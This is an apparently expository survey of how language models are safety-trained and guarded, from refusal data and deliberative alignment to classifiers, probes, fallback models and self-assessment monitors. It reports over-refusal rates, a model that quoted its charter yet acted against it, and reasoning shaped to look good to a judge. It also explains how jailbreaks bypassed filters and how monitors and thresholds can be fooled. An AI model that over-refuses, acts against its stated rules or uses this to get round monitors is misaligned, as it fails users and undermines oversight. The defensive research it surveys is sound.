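The later stages undid some of this improvement. The smaller model's safety average fell to 87.2 after preference optimisation and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, although its overall average rose. The larger model's safety average fell from 94.4 to 88.3. Most of the loss came during preference optimisation. Rewarding correct mathematics does not encourage good refusals, which may explain the small drop in the last stage. A developer who tested for safety only after supervised fine-tuning would have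 overestimated the safety of the finished model.

### How few examples are enough

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how much safety data a model needs. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-team dataset, rewrote them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, most of them refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and trained three small models on each mixture.

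Without safety examples, one model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the team checked by hand. Even 100 safety examples made the answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made a substantial difference. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

With 2,000 examples, however, the same model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues trained on at most 2,000 safety examples and tested direct requests rather than jailbreaks. Their results show that a small model quickly learns to refuse, but provide little evidence of how many examples it would need to withstand a determined attacker.

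What the examples contain probably matters more than how many there are. The 2,000 examples made up about 9% of the training data, and Llama 2's full safety set made up about 10%, yet Llama 2 rarely refused ordinary requests. This comparison is rough because the tests were different. But Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their model had seen too few harmless prompts that looked dangerous, and later work supports this. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced one of the datasets that Tulu 3 used, found that adding just 2,000 examples from that dataset improved safety significantly, but that training only on harmful requests led to exaggerated refusals.

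Gupta and colleagues measured how much it helps to mix harmless prompts into the training data. On one test made up of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, their Llama 3 model originally refused 22%. After training on the hardest harmful prompts alone, it refused 84%. When the training data also included an equal number of harmless look-alikes, it refused 49%, a large improvement but still more than twice the original rate.

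### What the cycle cannot find

Red teaming can only supply examples of failures that someone has found. Perez and colleagues similarly noted that passing every automated test is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of requests that the tests cover.

The Anthropic dataset had large gaps despite its size. The models had learned some programming, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for harmful code. Anthropic staff had also found successful types of attack that were missing from the dataset. To encourage creativity, the team had given the crowdworkers only loose instructions. They acknowledged that more specific instructions or more expert testers might have filled some of the gaps.

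Training on a known failure may also help only with requests that closely resemble it. *AutoRed* (2025) describes a small Llama 3 model that was fine-tuned on 2,000 automatically generated attacks and improved significantly on a harder set from the same generator. The team attributed the improvement to the similar style of the training data. Even grammar can matter, as a model that Bianchi and colleagues trained on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than one trained on instructions. Llama 2's 90% refusal rate for earlier attacks therefore does not show how the model would handle a new kind of attack.

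Testers also need enough subject knowledge to judge an answer. A crowdworker can tell that a reply is insulting, but usually not whether instructions for making a drug would work. They might therefore rate a confident but useless answer as severe, or a dangerous one as harmless. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their testers had this knowledge, and suggested bringing in specialist organisations.

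Language also limits what red-teaming finds. Meta's testers tried only to get harmful answers in English from *Llama 2*, though they sometimes wrote their prompts in other languages. Almost 90% of the model's pretraining text was also in English, and Meta described its performance in other languages as fragile. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) still warned that the new models might produce harmful content, particularly in languages other than English and in response to skilled red teamers.

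## Training models against written safety policies

A labelled example shows a model what to do in one case, and the model has to infer the rule from many such examples. Developers who change the rule may have to collect new labels. Since 2022, they have therefore moved towards using the written policy in training. At first the policy only guided another model that graded the answers, but newer methods also teach it to the model being trained.

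### From human labels to written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with a short list of principles in ordinary language, which the company called a constitution. A model answered harmful requests, criticized each answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model read pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used those choices to train a reward model, which guided reinforcement learning as in InstructGPT (2022). People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

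One aim was to get rid of the evasive answers that Anthropic's earlier harmless assistant gave. The company wanted the model to explain why it objected to a request. It also wanted to be able to change the rules without collecting new human labels.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) used much more specific rules, similar to the instructions a company gives its human labellers. In a simplified example, the model should flatly refuse a request. An answer with a short apology and a statement that it can't help scores 7 points, each fault, such as a judgemental tone, lowers the score by a point, and any disallowed content reduces it to 1. OpenAI broke such rules into true-or-false propositions about an answer, such as that it contains an apology. A language model checked each proposition, and a simple fitted formula turned the results into a safety score. OpenAI added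 this to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and used the total as the reward for reinforcement learning.

In both methods, the policy shapes the scores and the examples, but the finished model has never learned to recall the policy itself.

### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI announced deliberative alignment in December 2024 as the safety training for o1 and its other reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes it as constitutional AI plus chain of thought. The paper introducing the method, *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), attributes many safety failures to earlier training, which required models to answer immediately, even in difficult cases, and to infer the safety standards from labelled examples.

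OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data, and a set of prompts sorted by safety category. For each prompt, it puts the policy for that category into the system prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model, also given the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, chains of thought and answers.

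Suppose a user asks how to get back into an old email account. With a privacy policy in the system prompt, the model might reason in its chain of thought that the policy allows help with the user's own account but not with someone else's, and that the request doesn't make clear whose account it is. The answer could then explain the provider's official recovery process. After fine-tuning, the model should reason in a similar way without the policy in its prompt. Llama 2's context distillation also used an instruction to generate answers and then removed it, but Meta trained the model only on those answers, without any reasoning.

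Next, during reinforcement learning, the model answers more safety prompts, and a judge with access to the policy provides the reward. *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, points out that the judge scores the model's responses rather than its chain of thought. Rewarding the chain of thought directly could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good to the judge but has little to do with how it reaches its answer.

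No stage needs answers written or labelled by people. Guan and colleagues consider this important because fewer people are qualified to label a model's answers as it becomes more capable. They would rather use human experts to evaluate the result.

### How well deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It measures how well the models refuse harmful requests from StrongREJECT, which OpenAI combined with known jailbreaks, and how well they answer harmless requests from XSTest that look dangerous. Of the four models, o1 struck the best balance between the two. In one sample, a user disguised a request for help evading the police. The model worked out what the request meant in its chain of thought, cited the relevant policy there and then refused.

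This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, since o1 also reasoned better than the older models. OpenAI's tests with parts of the training removed are more informative, and showed that fine-tuning on policy-based reasoning gave the model a good starting point, which reinforcement learning then refined. The training also carried over to safety situations unlike those in the training data.

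Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thinks the method works well for the narrow purpose of getting a model to follow a content policy. He worries mainly that a model judges the outputs during training and people check the results only afterwards. If the written policy contains a mistake, training will make the model follow the mistake more reliably. He also points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests targeted models that did not reason about a policy, so attackers will probably develop new ones.

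A model can also learn to reason about safety and still give an unsafe answer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a version of the method on open-weight models. Seven reasoning models, the teachers, wrote policy-based reasoning, and the team used it to train six smaller students with up to 14 billion weights. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not always produce safer students. Weak teachers also damaged their students' general ability. The largest student lost about half its score on general tests after training on reasoning from a teacher with 1.5 billion weights.

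The team sampled eight answers to each harmful request and found that, for many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer, more than half of the samples were safe. The unsafe answers tended to be those for which training had changed the student's token probabilities least, which suggests that the original model's behaviour had survived despite the new reasoning. The team then had the student write eight answers and kept the one whose internal representation differed most from the original model's. On three tests, this reduced the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%. It also reduced scores by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge, and generating eight answers takes much more computation than generating one. These students learned from other, mostly larger models, whereas o1 learned from reasoning by a model of its own type, so OpenAI's version may retain less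 of the old behaviour.

### From refusals to safe completions

Deliberative alignment originally taught a model to either comply or refuse, relying heavily on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two versions of a question about fireworks. Both asked for the same technical details, but one sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 refused that version and answered the other in full. A stricter rule would have withheld the details in both cases, but it would also have turned away people with ordinary reasons to ask.

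OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 for safe completion, which means judging the model's answer rather than the user's request. It rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known car-theft methods but not practical instructions. The exception is that if users say they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it could give to others.

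The supervised stage follows the deliberative alignment recipe, but the instructions added to each prompt give the model three options. It can answer in full if the request is harmless, give general guidance without operational detail if the policy restricts the subject, or decline with a brief reason and constructive alternatives if it cannot safely help even in part. The judge again removes unsafe examples before fine-tuning.

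For reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on two scales from 0 to 1 and multiplies the scores:

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score h can be high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's wider interests by explaining a refusal well and suggesting a safe alternative.

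### One question and three answers

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. The person might own such a car, want to steal one, or write crime novels. A flat refusal says only that the model can't help. A full answer lists the equipment and steps. A safe completion explains in general terms that some thieves exploit the key's radio signal, then describes signal-blocking pouches and steering locks. The scores below are invented.

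| Answer | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Full answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Safe completion | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Training would strongly favour the safe completion. Under Llama 2's reward rule, the flat refusal would have scored higher on a tagged prompt, 1.0 to 0.9, because only safety would have counted. On an untagged prompt, a full answer with a safety score just above the threshold would have kept its entire helpfulness score, whereas multiplying that score by the safety score would reduce it sharply.

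The result still depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly gave the full answer a safety score of 0.8, the reward would be 0.72 and training would favour the dangerous answer. The table also shows that a useless refusal and a dangerous answer can earn almost the same reward, although the dangerous answer is far worse. The formula therefore works best when a safe and useful answer exists. For a request with no safe version, that answer would be a refusal that gives a reason and offers an alternative.

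### How safe completion compares with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini identically except for the safety method. In the other, they compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but also differed in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt, and another model graded the answers.

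In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on harmless and malicious prompts about the same. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal activity, though the extra failures were probably less severe. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts it rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered safety information or alternatives where the comparison model only refused. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

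OpenAI also had people who had not seen its policy compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. The share of answers with the worst safety rating was a third lower for the safe-completion model. The method therefore improved ratings from people as well as from OpenAI's own grader, although the reviewers may not have known whether a technical answer would work.

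The team used 620 prompts for the biology case study. A fully detailed answer to some of them could have helped someone cause biological harm, while the other prompts only looked dangerous. The two controlled models were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3 on these prompts, and its failures were less serious. Among the unsafe answers, a model grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair also showed a shift towards milder failures, so the training method probably explains part of this improvement. It is less clear that the method made GPT-5's failures in biology rarer, since the controlled models failed about equally often.

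### When partial help is too much

An attacker can't build on a flat refusal, but may be able to combine several partial answers into something dangerous. The reward scores one response at a time, so it does not directly address this risk. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that people often start with a legitimate-sounding purpose and then push for operational detail. Their policy counts troubleshooting and help with ideas as possible facilitation, so the model should become more cautious as the questions become more specific.

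Even a single partial answer can be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version. When a model answered the dual-use version in general terms but stayed on the risky subject, the grader judged 58% of the answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. The rate was 19% when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that.

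The 58% shows that leaving out the steps is often not enough to make an answer safe. It does not prove that leaving out detail makes an answer worse, because models may choose general answers for the riskiest questions. But an overview can still reveal a weak point or explain why an attack works. In the car example, advice on protecting a vehicle is probably safer than an overview of theft methods, even if both omit instructions.

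Small changes in wording also affected whether answers were safe. The team gave each model five versions of every dual-use question, all with the same meaning. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the questions, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the answers were mixed for the other 25%. A policy based on the output should in theory lead to the same result for all five versions.

To find out why models failed, the team gave them the questions they had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models still chose an unrestricted answer, which means they had not identified the risk. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could identify the right policy but did not reliably follow it when answering normally. Even so, it had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness of the 20 models, at 0.56 out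 of 1.

The prompts in this test were synthetic. The grader's severity ratings for dual-use answers differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the human raters differed from each other by an average of 0.56. All the conversations had only one turn, so the test could not measure how partial answers add up over several turns.

OpenAI still listed both deliberative alignment and safe completion among its training methods in October 2025. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers its refusals towards an explanation and safer alternatives.

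### Training from the policy alone

A developer may need to apply a new policy before it has any good examples. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, describe a method from Alibaba and the National University of Singapore that needs only the policy text. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The model in training answers each one twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. The team then calculates how much the policy changes its behaviour:

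score = average log-probability of the usual answer − average log-probability of the policy-guided answer

Both averages are per token and use the probabilities the model assigns without the policy. A high score means the model assigns a much higher probability to its usual answer, so it has more to learn from that request. The team keeps the requests with the highest scores.

During training, the model writes an answer without the policy in its prompt. At each token, the model's next-token probabilities are compared with those of a reference copy that has the policy in its prompt, and the model's weights are adjusted to reduce the KL divergence between the two. The model therefore gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer, and nobody has to write example answers or rank pairs of answers.

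These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the three models the team tested:

| Method | Average failure rate on four safety tests | Harmless look-alikes answered (XSTest) | Average on three capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.9% | 96.4% | 51.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 7.5% | 82.4% | 50.3% |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| PolicyAlign | 3.0% | 90.4% | 52.1% |

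PolicyAlign made the model slightly safer than ordinary fine-tuning did and reduced its usefulness much less. But if the reference copy that serves as teacher misinterprets a rule, the model in training will probably learn the same mistake, and there is no separate judge to catch it.

### Teaching the policy before fine-tuning

Anthropic's constitution has grown from the short list of 2022 into a detailed account of the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude’s Constitution*). *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported the change as a move away from a simple list of rules. The reasoning is that no list covers every case, so the model also needs to learn the reasons behind the rules. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often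 insufficient, and that explanations of why the behaviour was right and training on documents about the constitution carried over better to new situations.

Before any safety fine-tuning, a developer can train a model on synthetic documents that discuss the policy. This stage, called midtraining, follows pretraining and also uses next-token prediction. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards can adopt different values if their midtraining documents describe different policies.

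Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a shipping business in which a model picks crews either by following a charter or by maximising profit. They trained a model of about 110 billion weights on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. With 164 of those examples changed to favour profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. In ordinary conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

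Rules that appeared only in the documents also had a weaker effect. The team fine-tuned the model on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter's text. When the team trained a different model with reinforcement learning, that model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its chain of thought, then chose profit over following it.

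OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports that the effects of midtraining on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once a model was trained for reasoning. Neither study directly tested refusals of harmful requests. Baines and colleagues caution that their recipe may differ from those of the leading companies, which publish few details.

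## Classifiers, monitors and other guardrails around the model

Deliberative alignment and safe completion both leave the decision to the model that writes the answer. If a user misleads that model about the purpose of a request, nothing else in the training will catch the mistake. A developer can add a separate check by running classifiers alongside the model. An input classifier labels the user's message, and an output classifier labels the answer as the model writes it. Because a classifier only labels text, a developer can retrain it without changing the main model. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 within weeks in June 2026, after outside researchers reported a bypass.

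### From a constitution to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses a written set of rules to train a classifier that acts as a filter. Like the constitution used to train Claude, these rules are in ordinary language, but they only sort subjects into restricted and permitted ones. The rules for chemical weapons restrict help with acquiring or purifying certain chemicals, and permit explanations of high-school chemistry and common medications. The permitted categories are essential for limiting over-refusal, presumably because a classifier that learned only from the restricted ones could treat any mention of chemistry as a warning sign.

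A language model without harmlessness training writes requests in every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes examples where the first one refused by accident. The team translates and paraphrases the remaining examples, varies the system prompts, applies the styles of known jailbreaks, and adds further attacks from automated red teaming. The training set also includes ordinary harmless questions and answers from contractors, to reduce false alarms.

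If a new threat appears, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. As in other policy-based training, a mistake in the constitution carries over into the training data, in this case thousands of synthetic examples.

The output classifier has a harder task than the input classifier because users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it. It therefore estimates after every token whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues train it to minimise

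loss = λ · L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

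### What the first version stopped, and at what cost

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, although some harmful information did get out. One report looked like a success until the team traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which had let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

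The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests for a real product. Anthropic then trained a more practical version on a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests with new jailbreak attempts, Claude refused more than 95% with these classifiers, up from 14% without them. Refusals in real traffic on Anthropic's chat site rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. The result from 3,000 hours of human attacks came from the prototype and the modest increase in refusals from the later version, so Sharma and colleagues did not show that one system could achieve both.

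### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later round of tests exposed a weakness in the design. The output classifier judged an answer without the question. Some answers look innocent without the user's request, and the harm in some requests becomes apparent only when the model starts to respond.

Disguising an exchange in this way often makes the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but it scored 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. This gives some protection, since an attacker who gets past the filter may receive a poor answer. But the gap between the two scores suggests that other disguises could reduce the model's accuracy less.

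Anthropic replaced the pair of filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message first and then judges the answer in the context of the whole conversation. This took about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer. Anthropic then reduced the compute by adding a lighter detector that screens exchanges first, so that the exchange classifier runs only on suspicious ones. The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

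| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

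The saving in computing is large and easy to verify, but the evidence on safety is weaker because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in 198,000 queries to the last design. At the first design's rate they would have found about four, so the difference may be partly luck. Across the three later designs, they found eight in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate, which is harder to attribute to luck. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the filters protected different Claude models and the team changed the questions and rewards as testing went on.

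Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the last design in roughly 1,700 hours. But expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How a probe works

The cheap detector in the last design is a probe, which uses calculations that the main model has already made. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights it has learned and adds up the results:

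z_t = w · a_t + b

The activations at token t are a_t, the learned weights are w, and b is a constant. A standard function then converts z_t into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

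Training a probe for live use is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, but only one becomes dangerous later. A simple training method would push the probe towards estimating a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared paragraph.

The team made two changes to deal with this. It averaged z_t over a short run of tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. It also weighted each token's penalty in proportion to exp(z_t), using the averaged score, so a token with a score of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for calling the harmless opening harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm. This suits a live filter, where one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

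On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is one reason not to let it block anything by itself.

### Why rare harms call for two stages

Most conversations are harmless, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. A filter with 95% recall catches 95% of the harmful ones, or 950. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, it produces 9,990 false alarms, and only about one flag in twelve is correct.

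Now suppose a probe checks every conversation first. It catches 98% of the harmful ones, wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and passes everything it flags to a classifier with 97% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

| System | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Probe alone | 980 | 49,950 | 2% |
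| Probe, then classifier | 951 | 999 | 49% |

The two stages together catch as many harmful conversations as the single filter and raise a tenth as many false alarms. The classifier runs on 50,930 conversations, about 5% of the total, so the developer can use a larger and better one. That share is realistic, since Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic over a month.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the classifier has the same error rates on the conversations the probe flags as on all traffic. In practice, the two might make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist's question about poisons. In the worst case, the probe flags every harmless conversation that the classifier would wrongly flag. The probe would then save computing, but the classifier would still raise 19,980 false alarms, as many as it would raise alone on all the traffic.

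Shared misses have the opposite effect in the two-stage system. It blocks a conversation only if both detectors flag it, so it misses any harmful conversation that either one misses. If their errors are independent, it misses about 49 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. If the 20 that the probe misses are all among the 30 that the classifier would miss, it misses only 30.

When the probe escalates an exchange, Anthropic's design takes a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores instead of requiring both to flag it. A very high score from the probe can therefore outweigh a low one from the classifier.

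### The two stages in Fable 5.1

Anthropic uses the same basic arrangement for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, with a probe that screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. Anthropic weighted the classifier's training data towards longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible.

This probe seems to detect a subject more than an attack. Cunningham and colleagues had drawn that distinction between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's. OpenAI's first filter checked whether a conversation was about a high-risk field such as biology before a more compute-intensive one examined it, while Anthropic's first stage looked for jailbreak attempts. The advantage of a subject filter is that an attacker must hide the whole topic to get past it, but it also sends many ordinary programmers' questions to the second stage.

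Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially every example in Anthropic's test of whether they cover each category of harmful cyber activity. The test can therefore no longer show improvement, and it doesn't measure how well the classifiers work against someone who adapts to them.

After a block, Opus 4.8 usually takes over as the fallback model, so the conversation can continue. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the user also gets a notice.

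If a programmer asks Fable to repair a login page and the classifier mistakes the request for an attack, a flat block leaves the programmer without an answer. With fallback, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which probably repairs the page, though perhaps less well. An attacker whose request is also sent to Opus 4.8 gets a less capable model that may refuse too. Because fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, a developer can set a stricter filter than users would otherwise tolerate.

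This method predates Fable. CyberScoop reported that in 2025, when filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 interrupted a conversation, users could continue it with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less risky. The method requires a fallback model that is good enough to be useful but too weak to be dangerous. As models improve, the developer has to keep checking that the fallback is still safe for each subject. In August 2026, for example, Fable 5's blocked biology requests went to Opus 5, while an older model handled its blocked cyber requests.

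### The safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it blocks. A lower threshold gives a wider safety margin, so a request has to look more clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

Suppose the developer in the invented example above lowers the classifier's threshold, so that its recall rises from 97% to 99% and its false-positive rate from 2% to 6%. The system now catches about 970 harmful conversations instead of 951, but false alarms rise from 999 to 2,997. For each additional harmful conversation it catches, it flags about 100 more harmless ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile for biological weapons but not for insulting jokes.

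A margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks, many of which work only on a narrow range of requests or shift the classifier's judgement slightly. If the classifier already blocks the harmless requests next to the dangerous ones, an attacker who moves the boundary slightly gets only the harmless ones. Anthropic judged in June that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were of this minor kind. A universal jailbreak would defeat the margin and everything behind it.

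A developer can narrow the margin by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by training a classifier that tells the cases apart better. Anthropic took the second approach when it updated Fable 5's biology filter in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and generated new training data. In its tests, fallbacks for biology fell by about 85%. Anthropic also confirmed that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't report how much the old and new classifiers missed, so it is unclear whether the update made the filter less safe.

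### What a system prompt adds

Safety instructions in a system prompt are the easiest guardrail to add, because they require no new model and the developer can change them in minutes. They made a large difference for Fable 5.1. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, without the production classifiers. The model failed to give a harmless answer 5.33% of the time with no system prompt and 0.47% of the time with the chat site's prompt. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from zero to 0.34%.

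The prompt substantially reduced the model's tendency to decline a question about illegal drugs and then give related practical detail. An instruction can correct this kind of tendency because the model can already answer more carefully. Anthropic also adjusts the system prompts of deployed models when it finds a problem through monitoring, and can pass its findings to the teams that train the next model.

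The chat site's system prompt protects only people who use the chat site. A business that uses the model through the developer interface writes its own system prompt and may leave out the safety instructions. The same model also processes the prompt and writes the answer, so the prompt cannot provide an independent check on the model's judgement.

### Monitoring and account enforcement

Live filters have to work within moments, usually from one conversation, while monitoring done afterwards can take longer and find patterns across days and accounts. For example, one question about how a bank verifies customers is ordinary, but an account that sends the same question about 40 banks and also requests scripts for impersonating bank staff is probably being used to prepare a fraud.

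When a request violates its policy, Anthropic may block or modify the model's output, or restrict or close the account, according to ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*. According to SC Media, OpenAI uses automated and human review, and considers how severe the violation was, whether the user has done it before and what the law requires. Someone who loses an account may open another, so enforcement works best when accounts are hard to replace, for example because the provider verifies customers' identities.

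Another disadvantage of live blocking is that attackers can see which requests fail, then change them and try again. A silent monitor gives no such feedback, but it lets the first harmful answers through.

### Self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation. It also includes a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the assessment.

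The method adds little computation because it reuses intermediate results that are still in memory after the model processes the conversation. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at less than 2%.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. The stronger classifier was another language model with detailed instructions, so the 78% measures agreement between two models and doesn't account for harm that both missed.

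A 1% false-positive rate would also be a problem if every flag led to a penalty, because the invented traffic above would produce 9,990 false flags. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with several serious ones in a day to its safety team. A harmless user may trigger a flag once but is much less likely to do it repeatedly, unless their ordinary work, such as toxicology, keeps setting off the same false alarm.

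Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate assessments by Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that had read the full rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments with the right format, category and priority. When the team removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many cases of the removed kind. In a test of four model sizes, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, again with 1% false positives. Detection seems to depend heavily on general understanding of the conversation, which a small specialised filter often lacks. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which introduces an independent benchmark, found that the specialised filtering products it tested performed poorly.

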